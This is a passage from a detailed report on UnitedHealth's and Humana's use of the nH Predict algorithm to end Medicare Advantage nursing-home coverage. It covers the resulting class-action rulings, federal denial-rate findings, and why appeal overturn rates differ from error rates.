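NaviHealth also decided whether some patients could enter a nursing home for rehabilitation. In December 2023, STAT reported that internal rules prevented frontline reviewers from approving certain requests, including most of those for people who already lived permanently in nursing homes, people whose dementia might limit their therapy, and people with wounds. The reviewers had to send these requests to medical directors, who almost always refused them, according to a current and a former employee.

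Like EviCore's threshold, these rules did not deny care by themselves, but they sent more requests to doctors, the only people who could deny it. NaviHealth said these cases were complex enough to need a doctor. It disputed that its doctors denied nearly all of them, but also said it did not know its denial rates.

NaviHealth lifted the restrictions in early November 2023, shortly before federal audits were due to begin. It said an internal review had found that frontline staff could handle more of these cases. The current employee said managers then asked reviewers to log each approval for a long-term nursing-home resident in a spreadsheet. A spokesperson said she was unaware of any such instruction.

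### What has changed since 2023

STAT News' *UnitedHealth discontinues a controversial brand amid scrutiny of algorithmic care denials* (October 2023) reported that the company was dropping the naviHealth name. The business became Optum Home & Community Care in January 2024, according to Becker's *UnitedHealthcare to cut prior authorization by 10%*. In April 2025 it stopped requiring prior authorization or reviews during treatment for home health care in more than 30 states, but the change does not cover nursing-home stays. UnitedHealthcare's *Home health prior authorization review process no longer required* (2025) presents the change as part of a wider reduction in paperwork.

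The software remains in use under a shorter name. Optum's *Post Acute Care Provider Forum* (2026), a set of slides for nursing homes, follows a fictional patient called Alice. A care coordinator reviews the request for her admission, and approvals typically last three to five days. After she arrives, the coordinator completes a "Predict Assessment" and gives the report to her and her clinical team. The coordinator reviews her progress as needed and completes another assessment when she leaves.

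Sharing the report with patients would be an improvement if it happens routinely. In 2023 Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients, said her clients never received it and she often found it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said at the time that it routinely shared the findings, if not the report itself. A patient who has the report can point out what the software missed, such as a doctor's order to stay off a broken leg.

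It is not publicly known whether the 1% target still exists. UnitedHealth refused to give the plaintiffs its records of employee discipline. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

### The company's outside reviews

UnitedHealth has paid for two outside reviews of how it manages care. For the first, published in December 2025, the consulting firm FTI examined 62 regulatory audits from the previous two years. It found no documented corrective action after nine of them, according to Healthcare Dive. UnitedHealth promised 23 improvements to care management and other parts of its business. In UnitedHealth Group's *Our Commitment to Strong Performance and Progress* (2026), its chief executive announced that all 23 were in place.

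UnitedHealth Group's summary, *Care Services Management Report and Context*, emphasizes that the company's Medicaid and commercial plans fully met accreditation benchmarks. It gives no such result for Medicare Advantage, where the company uses nH Predict.

The second review, published in November 2026, covered how UnitedHealthcare writes its medical policies. The reviewers examined nine policies, on subjects such as blood-cancer tests and sleep apnea, and found that clinical research supported all nine. But they did not evaluate how employees apply the criteria, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) noted in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*. A sound policy does not protect a patient if the employees applying it have a target to meet. UnitedHealth's summary of the two reviews mentions neither nH Predict nor nursing-home stays.

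The second review, Discoveries in Health Policy's *United Health Care Undergoes Audit of its Medical Policy Development Process* (2026), does describe one practice that could help. It reports that the policy team receives monthly data on appeals and overturned decisions, and looks for signs that a policy is unclear or out of date. In 2023, NaviHealth also tracked appeals for each coordinator. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her numbers were too high and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. She answered that patients often felt unsafe going home or thought they needed more therapy.

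## The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

Two proposed class actions challenge the use of nH Predict to end coverage of nursing-home stays. The estates of two UnitedHealthcare members sued UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. Members of plans run by Humana, another naviHealth client, sued that company in Kentucky on December 12, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. In April 2024, an amended complaint in the UnitedHealth case added more plaintiffs, including living members. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the California plaintiffs in the PxDx litigation, also represents plaintiffs in both cases.

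The Minnesota case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, as Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Five of the eight named plaintiffs are now estates. William Hull, who joined the case with the amended complaint, died in February 2026, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Party* (2026).

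Both companies say doctors made the decisions. No court has found that the tool replaced doctors. So far the judges have ruled on which claims can go ahead and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over.

### Two barriers in the Medicare Act

A patient who disputes a Medicare Advantage denial must normally finish Medicare's appeals process before suing, a requirement that lawyers call exhaustion. After the insurer refuses, the patient goes through a reconsideration, a hearing before an administrative law judge and a review by the Medicare Appeals Council. Frances Walter waited more than a year just for a judge's decision. Patients cannot avoid the requirement by suing under state law if the suit really challenges a refusal to pay.

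The second barrier is preemption, meaning that the Medicare Act overrides state law. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage replace "any State law or regulation" that applies to these plans, except laws on licensing and insurers' solvency. Courts have generally read that phrase to include at least some common law, the judge-made rules on contracts, fraud and other wrongs. The test in both cases is whether a claim would regulate the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrate that standard's purpose.

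California's law on medical reviewers survived in the PxDx case because ERISA exempts insurance laws. It would probably not help a Medicare Advantage member, though, because federal rules already cover how these plans make decisions.

Together, the barriers make it hard to sue over a nursing-home stay. Plaintiffs who argue that a patient needed more care are disputing a benefit, so they must finish their appeals first. If they argue instead that state law required a better review, the federal rules on how plans review claims are an obstacle.

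### Suing over the insurer's promise

The plaintiffs overcame both barriers by relying on the insurers' own documents. Every member receives an Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the terms of the plan. In its version, UnitedHealth named "clinical services staff" and "physicians" as the people who decide claims and did not mention artificial intelligence.

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that a court could apply ordinary contract law to UnitedHealth's documents to decide whether the company had kept that promise. Because the court would not have to rule on what Medicare covers or how a plan ought to review claims, the Medicare Act did not override the contract claims. Tunheim refused UnitedHealth permission to seek reconsideration but confirmed that the claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's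 *Order* (2026) on evidence.

Six months later, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky adopted his reasoning in the Humana case, in her *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). Humana argued that its Evidence of Coverage was not a contract, but Jennings quoted the document's description of itself as "part of our contract with you".

Humana also argued that CMS, the agency that oversees these plans, already has rules against misleading members, so a contract suit would regulate the same subject. Jennings answered that, on the plaintiffs' account, no member would ever complete the appeals, so CMS would never review Humana's conduct. This answer is incomplete because the rules Humana cited let CMS act against an insurer on its own initiative, though such action would not necessarily compensate members for a broken promise.

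The wording that saved the claim against UnitedHealth may also make it harder to prove. NaviHealth's care coordinators are often nurses or therapists, so UnitedHealth could argue that they are "clinical services staff" and that its promise allows them to help decide. The plaintiffs would then have to show that neither the coordinators nor the doctors really decided. In the PxDx case, Judge Drozd refused to treat a click as a decision, but the plans there promised that a medical director would decide.

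### Why unfinished appeals did not end the cases

The Humana plaintiffs admitted that they had not finished their Medicare appeals. Judge Jennings reviewed each claim and found that most did not require finished appeals, because a member could win without proving that Humana should have paid for any care. She read the contract claim as alleging that members paid premiums for an individual assessment by medical professionals but got an assessment by software. The proposed class for that claim includes everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, even people who never asked for care.

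Jennings excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals for any claims that did require it, because she found that further appeals would be futile if the allegations were true. Sharon Merkley allegedly received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal, and five more after a later hospital stay. The plaintiffs also allege that Humana pays most of the claims that reach an administrative law judge, which ends the dispute before anyone can finish the appeals and go to court.

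Jennings also found that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Some patients had allegedly gone without care and ended up in the hospital, and a later payment could not undo that. She cited Tunheim's ruling in support.

The two parts of her decision are in some tension. Jennings treated the suit as a dispute about premiums when deciding whether the appeals requirement applied, but relied on the harm from denied care when excusing the plaintiffs from it. She also noted that higher courts have limited such exceptions to cases where patients would otherwise get no review. The allegation that Humana prevents anyone from finishing the appeals process seems to meet that standard, but the plaintiffs still have to prove it, and an appeals court could disagree.

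### Which claims survived

| Claim | UnitedHealth (February 2025) | Humana (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Survived |
| Breach of the duty of good faith implied in a contract | Survived | Survived |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | Survived |
| Fraud | No fraud claim remains | Survived |
| State insurance and unfair-practices claims | Dismissed | Dismissed |

The Humana plaintiffs conceded at a hearing in April 2025 that the Medicare Act overrode three of their claims, including one for insurance bad faith. Judge Jennings dismissed another claim, brought under a North Carolina law against unfair competition, because federal regulations already govern how plans must decide insurance claims and how quickly.

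Unjust enrichment is a claim to recover money that someone unfairly kept. The Minnesota plaintiffs accused UnitedHealth of taking their money while intending to deny payments it owed. Tunheim held that a court could not evaluate those payments without ruling on what Medicare covers. The Kentucky plaintiffs accused Humana of charging premiums for a review it never provided, and Jennings held that a court could settle that claim by reading Humana's contract.

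The outcomes therefore differed in large part because of how the lawyers worded the claims. Jennings wrote in one sentence of her opinion that the Medicare Act overrides the unjust enrichment claim, but her analysis and final order both let it proceed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) also lists it among the surviving claims.

The fraud claim is that Humana hid its use of nH Predict from people choosing a plan. The plaintiffs must show that Humana had a duty to tell them, that its silence led them to buy the plan, and that they lost money as a result. Humana argued that any such duty would come from the Medicare Act, so federal law should govern the claim. Jennings disagreed, reasoning that a court need only decide whether Humana misled members by not mentioning the software in its contract.

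The good-faith claim may help the plaintiffs if the companies followed the exact wording of their promises. Jennings explained that under Kentucky law a plaintiff does not usually have to show a breach of the contract's terms, only conduct that denied them what both sides had intended. That could include a doctor signing a decision that staff targets had already shaped. The claim may be narrower in Minnesota because Tunheim has limited both contract claims to the terms of the Evidence of Coverage.

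### The companies' defense

UnitedHealth has maintained in court that medical directors made every adverse decision. It says the suit rests on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict made coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) complains that the company's lawyers had repeatedly told the plaintiffs that the central allegation was false.

Humana gives much the same answer. In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing about the schedule, it called the allegations "categorically false". It said it expects the evidence to show that doctors decided each denial of post-acute care individually and based their decisions "solely on the applicable Medicare coverage criteria".

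If the companies are right, the plaintiffs' main argument fails even if the predictions were very inaccurate. Both complaints allege that patients win about 90% of appeals, but even a very high rate of mistaken denials would not show who made those mistakes.

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the initial exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict in place of medical directors for the named plaintiffs. It planned to then ask for judgment without a trial. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused the request in the court's *Order* (2025), finding the facts and the legal issues too entangled to separate.

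The proposal had some merit because it would have been cheaper, and a similar early inquiry in the PxDx case established that Cigna had not used its system on three plaintiffs' claims. But the eight patients' files would probably show that a doctor signed each decision, which UnitedHealth already says. They would show much less about whether staff targets had influenced the recommendations those doctors received.

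### What UnitedHealth must hand over

The two sides then disagreed about the scope of the evidence. On March 9, 2026, Elkins ruled on seven categories of documents and information that UnitedHealth had refused to provide in full. The table covers six of these categories.

| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | It need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on post-acute care | Claims policies and staff training for nursing homes, and documents that discuss nH Predict | Documents on whether it met generally accepted medical standards |
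| Development of nH Predict | How the tool works, its design goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Finances | Projected savings on post-acute claims, and plans to use naviHealth for those claims | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI used on post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
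| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | No exclusions |

Because the source code and data are excluded, the plaintiffs' experts cannot rerun the predictions or test their accuracy. That gap would be serious in a case about bad predictions, but it matters less here because the contract claims are about who made the decisions. Design documents and staff records are probably more useful for showing that, and Elkins specifically allowed the plaintiffs to look for evidence that naviHealth had designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions.

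UnitedHealth had produced staff-incentive records only for medical directors involved in nursing-home claims. It left out the coordinators, whose targets are the best-documented sign of pressure to follow the software. With records for both groups, the plaintiffs can see whether the doctors had similar targets.

The remaining category concerned the people who decided to issue notices ending coverage. UnitedHealth had identified the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims, along with nine people who trained staff. Elkins found its answer about the notices insufficient and ordered the company to provide more names and contact details.

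UnitedHealth had objected that thousands of current and former employees, coordinators as well as doctors, were involved in these decisions. This seems slightly inconsistent with its statement that about 130 medical directors make them, though some of the employees may only have made recommendations.

UnitedHealth also said it had not used nH Predict before July 1, 2019, and objected to producing older documents. Elkins ordered it to produce the claims policies and training materials from January 2017 onward, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after it began using the tool. If coordinators were already under pressure to shorten stays in 2018, the software may have mattered less than the plaintiffs believe.

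The company won an important point about where it used the tool. Elkins accepted a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, or for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat seriously ill patients for long periods. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. Their case therefore concerns nursing homes, and statistics that combine all three kinds of care are not enough on their own to show what the tool did.

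UnitedHealth originally had until March 30 to comply. After it said the records were too numerous and complex, Elkins gave it until April 29 to hand over tens of thousands of documents, Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The plaintiffs did not oppose the company's later request for another short extension, and Elkins granted it in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

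### How much a broken promise costs

The contract argument let the plaintiffs' lawsuits go forward, but it also makes their losses hard to measure. A court could count the cost of the care that patients had to buy or go without. But to award that amount, it might have to decide whether Medicare covered the care, which would revive the arguments about appeals and federal law.

The plaintiffs have therefore emphasized a different measure, which they call a "price premium". They say members overpaid for their plans because UnitedHealth charged for clinicians' review and provided something less valuable. Alternatively, they ask for compensation for the breaches of contract themselves.

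Calculating an overpayment requires knowing how the government sets prices. Each year a Medicare Advantage insurer sends CMS a bid, its projected monthly cost per member, and CMS compares the bid with a benchmark for the county. If the approved bid is above the benchmark, members' premiums or other sources cover the difference. If it is below, the insurer returns part of the difference to the government and spends the rest on extra benefits.

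Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 a month and an insurer bids $1,030, so members pay a $30 premium. If the insurer should have bid $1,010 because it expected nH Predict to shorten nursing-home stays, each member overpaid by $20 a month. But if it bid $960 when it should have bid $940, members paid no premium either way and lost at most some extra benefits. UnitedHealth says many of its members pay no premium, and those members would have trouble showing they overpaid.

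In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked for UnitedHealth's bids since 2017. According to UnitedHealth, they said on an April 30 call that they suspected the company had given CMS inaccurate forecasts of how much care members would use, and that this had kept its rates too high. UnitedHealth denies misleading CMS and points out that the plaintiffs have no fraud claim left.

On August 10, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine. To leave rates to the regulator, the doctrine prevents courts from awarding damages by comparing a price the regulator approved with the price it might otherwise have approved, even if a company allegedly obtained the approval by fraud. UnitedHealth argued that the doctrine would completely bar the new theory of damages because CMS reviews and approves the bids.

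The plaintiffs objected mainly to the timing of UnitedHealth's request for the defense. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they said they had alleged overpayment in their first complaint in 2023 and described the price premium in July 2024 and again in September 2025. They also said UnitedHealth had identified the defense by May 14 but waited almost three months to ask for it. UnitedHealth answered that it did not need the defense until the plaintiffs brought in its bids to CMS, and that it spent those months trying to reach an agreement.

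Elkins allowed the defense on September 1 after a 41-minute hearing. She issued no written order, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She decided only that UnitedHealth could raise the defense at this stage, not whether it would succeed.

Much may depend on what UnitedHealth told CMS. The plaintiffs cite an earlier Minnesota case in which the court refused to apply the doctrine because an insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to its regulator. The plaintiffs have asked for everything UnitedHealth told the government about nH Predict outside formal investigations. If the company never mentioned the tool, it will have a harder time arguing that CMS approved a price for coverage that included the tool.

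An injunction would avoid the problem of measuring losses. The Humana plaintiffs want the court to order that medical professionals assess each claim individually, and Jennings saw no conflict between that request and the appeals requirement. Such an order would address nominal review more directly than a refund of premiums would, though it would not repay anyone.

### Both cases before class certification

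Neither case has reached the stage at which a judge decides whether the members can sue as a class. Humana says the nationwide class proposed in Kentucky probably includes millions of people and does not meet the rules for class actions. A claim about a promise made to every member suits a class action better than a dispute about each patient's recovery, but members chose different plans and paid different premiums, and some never entered a nursing home.

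The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the Kentucky plaintiffs until October 15, 2026, to request class status. They got 16 extra weeks after agreeing, among other things, that Humana could add a defense the order does not name. Humana has until January 13, 2027, to respond, and the plaintiffs have until April 13 to reply.

By July, Humana had handed over nearly all the emails the plaintiffs had requested, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026). Three former naviHealth employees, represented by the plaintiffs' lawyers, had also produced documents. Humana plans to question the plaintiffs and some of their relatives under oath, and may also question the former employees.

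The Minnesota case is at a similar point. UnitedHealth said in August that nobody had yet given a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) and the trial was more than 18 months away. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to present expert evidence for class status. When Elkins allowed the filed-rate defense, she moved that deadline to October 14 and told both sides to propose new dates for the later stages.

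As of early December 2026, no later ruling in either case appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the plaintiffs met their October deadlines.

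## Government reviews of denied nursing and rehabilitation care

Two federal bodies have published more than the lawsuits, which have so far made few of the insurers' internal records public. A Senate subcommittee obtained documents and denial rates from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services counted denials and appeals at 19 insurers. Their figures mostly concern admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuits over nH Predict are about when payment for a stay ends.

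### Denial rates at the three largest insurers

In May 2023, two months after STAT's first story on nH Predict, the subcommittee asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, for their records. Together they covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the staff of the Democratic majority, draws on more than 280,000 pages from the three companies. It gives the share of admission requests that each one refused at first:

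| Insurer and type of care | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
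| Humana, long-term acute care hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term acute care hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for the three types of care combined rose the most, from 8.7% to 22.7%, or from roughly 22,000 denials in 2019 to 75,000 in 2022. About 60% of the extra denials were for skilled nursing, which the company had rarely refused before. Regulators could not have seen this in the figures insurers had to report, because those figures combined all services, and UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

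At CVS the rates rose less, but the number of requests the company reviewed grew by 57.5% while membership grew by about 40%. The subcommittee emphasizes a 54% increase in Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The 2020 rate was unusually low because Humana suspended some of its requirements during the pandemic. Compared with 2019, the increase was 7%.

### Software in the internal documents

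In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those for people to review. The model weighed a service's existing denial rate, its potential for fraud or waste, and the labor that automatic approval would save. Committee minutes from April record that the test produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

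The innocent explanation given in the minutes is that, for some requests, reviewers had found evidence against approval that the original review missed. If so, the model made reviews both faster and more accurate. But reviews would also become faster and harsher if the model steered reviewers toward a reason to deny and they stopped reading once they had one. UnitedHealthcare could have tested for this by giving the same files to doctors who did not know what the model had recommended, but the subcommittee describes no such test.

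The same committee approved a second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to the evidence in a patient's file. In tests it cut six to ten minutes from each review. Cigna's dashboard listed only four minutes for an entire prior authorization, so UnitedHealthcare's reviewers had evidently been taking longer than that. When committee members asked about bias, they heard that the doctor or nurse had to verify the evidence. This check guards against misleading passages, but a reviewer who looks only at what the software flagged will not notice evidence it missed.

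All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automation could approve requests but never issue a final medical denial. In 2019, CVS tested a predictive model on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests and found that the financial result depended heavily on how it set up the approvals. A setting that maximized savings produced a net gain of about $3.6 million. One that maximized automatic approvals lost more than $400,000, because the model approved more requests that CVS staff thought it should have denied.

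CVS called these approvals "mistakes". They made up 5.2% of the results for post-acute care and 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions, and a later presentation suggested approving only 2% of post-acute requests automatically. The company did not use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing. The model was trained on CVS's past decisions. If reviewers had wrongly denied care to a certain kind of patient in 2017, approving a similar patient would have counted as an error in the test.

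CVS's reviewers could also see the results of its predictive tools when they decided a case. The company said it did not direct them to read those results or base their decisions on them. But a doctor who has seen a recommendation before deciding is not giving a fully independent opinion.

CVS had much more to gain from denying inpatient admissions than from automating their review. In October 2022 it estimated that automating up to 174,000 first reviews would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. With PxDx, properly reviewing a cheap test cost more than the insurer could save by refusing it. But an insurer that saves $11,000 by refusing an admission can easily afford an hour of a doctor's time, so the cost of reviewing does not explain a nominal review of post-acute care.

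The documents from Humana show managers influencing reviewers directly, but not whether predictive software affected its denials. More than 120 reviewers attended each of two training sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, in November and December 2021. In both sessions, the correct answer to the example case was a denial, and the December slides stressed that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention". Humana's denial rate for them rose from 49.5% in 2021 to 61.4% in 2022. The increase did not require any software, though some of the new denials may have been justified, since the slides used accepted medical criteria.

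### What the timing can and cannot prove

UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose while it was introducing automation and handing post-acute care to naviHealth. This makes a connection plausible, and the company knew from its own test that one of the tools had increased denials. But the subcommittee did not establish whether software or human discretion caused the overall rise, and parts of the pattern do not fit the software explanation well.

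UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing nearly tripled in 2020, before the committee had considered the new model and before the company transferred this work to naviHealth. Its denial rate for inpatient rehabilitation rose from 41.8% to 71.4% over the next two years, although naviHealth has sworn in the Minnesota lawsuit that it does not use nH Predict for those facilities. Humana had been a naviHealth client since 2017, and its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare started from a very low rate and was still denying less skilled nursing care than CVS at the end of the period. UnitedHealthcare may simply have adopted stricter policies.

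NaviHealth could still have raised denials through its staff and internal rules as well as its software. A naviHealth slide from January 2022 describes a coordinator completing nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the slide was wrong if it suggested that the tool decided admissions.

A stronger test would compare patients whose requests went to naviHealth with similar patients whose requests went to other reviewers in the same month. The inspector general's later figures allow a rough version of this comparison.

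### The inspector general's figures for June 2024

The Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) audits the department's programs, including Medicare. In June 2026 it published two reports on requests for care that patients and their doctors had made in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the study had 29.3 million members, or 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to Healthcare Dive. Dehoff (2026), writing for a providers' association, reports about 3,200 requests for long-term care hospitals and 19,400 for inpatient rehabilitation.

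KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) collects the main results. The last column of the table shows the share of denials that people appealed multiplied by the share of appeals they won.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
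| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

A denial delayed care by five or six days on average. Most of these patients waited in a hospital, where many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge.

NaviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97% of those they appealed. The gap in denial rates is suggestive but fairly small, and naviHealth's patients may have differed from the others.

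The difference between groups of patients was much larger. Insurers and their contractors refused skilled care to 40% of people who already lived in nursing homes and to 11% of everyone else. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that some insurers suggested nursing home residents might be too impaired to take part in daily therapy. NaviHealth lifted its internal restrictions on approving skilled care for these residents in November 2023, seven months before the period the inspector general studied, but its denial rate for them was still nearly 50% higher than other insurers'.

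Insurers objected to the reports. Their trade association, AHIP, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from faulty paperwork and that post-acute care is known for waste. The Better Medicare Alliance, another industry group, pointed out that plans had dropped millions of prior authorizations since 2024. Both points have some merit, and the inspector general acknowledged that the data could not show whether any particular denial was inappropriate. But waste and bad paperwork do not easily explain why one insurer refused 0.4% of skilled nursing requests and another 23%, when both must cover what traditional Medicare covers.

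HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. It also recommends that CMS find out why denial and reversal rates vary so much. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree. Both recommendations remained open, with an update due on December 7, 2026.

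### The senators' letters

On July 14, 2026, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican member of the subcommittee, wrote to the three largest insurers about these results. The letter to UnitedHealthcare, from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), argues that the problem has, "if anything, intensified" since the 2024 report. The figures are more mixed than that:

| Insurer | Skilled nursing, 2022 → June 2024 | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
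|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 12.6% → 12.9% | 71.4% → 66% | 83.7% → 71% |
| Humana | 6.3% → 13.5% | 51.3% → 54% | 61.4% → 72% |

The senators told UnitedHealthcare that its increase in skilled nursing denials would mean thousands more denials a year. At the company's 2022 volume, a rise of 0.3 percentage points would add only about 800, though the number of requests may have grown. The senators did not mention that the company's two other denial rates had fallen. Their case against Humana is stronger, because its denial rate for skilled nursing had more than doubled. Comparing a single month with a full year is also unreliable.

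The letter to Humana in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* gives the company's denial rate for inpatient rehabilitation as 72%. This is probably an error, since MedCity News (2026) reports 54% for rehabilitation and 72% for long-term care hospitals.

The senators asked for answers by July 28. Several of their questions covered things neither investigation had measured. They asked how many notices ending nursing home coverage each insurer had issued since 2023, how many patients appealed and won, and how soon those patients received another notice. The answers would show whether Gary Bent's three denials in one month were unusual. The senators also asked how many reviewers were doctors and what the companies had done since October 2025 to keep predictive software from unduly influencing clinicians. They did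 not specifically ask how long reviewers spent on each case or how often they disagreed with the software.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Insurers reversed 95% of the skilled nursing denials that people appealed, but the error rate among all such denials is probably lower, since people tend to appeal the ones that look most wrong. Suppose insurers issue 1,000 denials of skilled nursing care. At the June 2024 rates, people appeal 180 and win 171, and nobody re-examines the other 820. The appeals alone show only that the share of mistaken denials is between 17%, if all 820 were correct, and 99%, if all 820 were wrong.

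KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that, across all Medicare Advantage services, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials that year and at least partly won 80.7% of those appeals. That is 115 appeals and about 93 full or partial reversals for every 1,000 denials.

| If this share of the denials nobody appealed were wrong | Mistaken skilled nursing denials | Mistaken denials, all services |
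|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 58% | 54% |
| The same share as among appealed denials | 95% | 81% |

A reversal does not prove that the original denial was a mistake, although the table treats it that way. A doctor may send a missing document with the appeal, in which case both the denial and the reversal were correct. An insurer may also reverse a denial for strategic reasons. If it upholds a Medicare Advantage denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public star rating. Humana made the same point in a training slide included in the Senate documents. If few people appeal, an insurer may find it cheaper to concede those cases than to defend them.

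This may partly explain why overturn rates differ between types of insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the most recent figures, for standard requests in 2025. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of these requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials. In Medicaid plans and the federal insurance marketplace, where no independent review follows automatically, insurers reversed 47% and 43% respectively. The 67% is lower than the 2024 figure, but that figure covered more companies and included urgent requests, so Medicare Advantage insurers have not necessarily become less willing to reverse denials.

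Mistakes can also go undetected when patients don't appeal. The patients least able to appeal may be the sickest, or those with no family to help, and their denials could be wrong just as often as the ones that people contest. Insurers can influence the overturn rate too. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to be appealed, with the stated aim of making the correct decision early. But if the company reviewed cases more carefully only for patients who would otherwise have appealed, its overturn rate would fall while everyone else's denials stayed the same.

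The lawsuits over nH Predict involve the same problem. The complaints allege that patients win about 90% of appeals. That figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, though people often cite it as a 90% error rate for the software. If patients appealed 100 of 1,000 denials and won 90, the appeals would have exposed mistakes in 9% of all the denials and left 900 unexamined.

A fair test of nH Predict's accuracy would compare its estimates with the time each patient needed, including patients who went home on schedule and had nothing to appeal. The error rate could therefore differ from the share of denials that were mistaken. If 1,000 denials came from 5,000 predicted stays and 900 of them were wrong, 90% of the denials would be mistaken, but those mistakes would make up only 18% of the predictions. The inspector general's 95% figure does not establish the tool's error rate either,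 because it concerns admissions, which UnitedHealthcare says the tool does not decide.

### Re-examining a random sample

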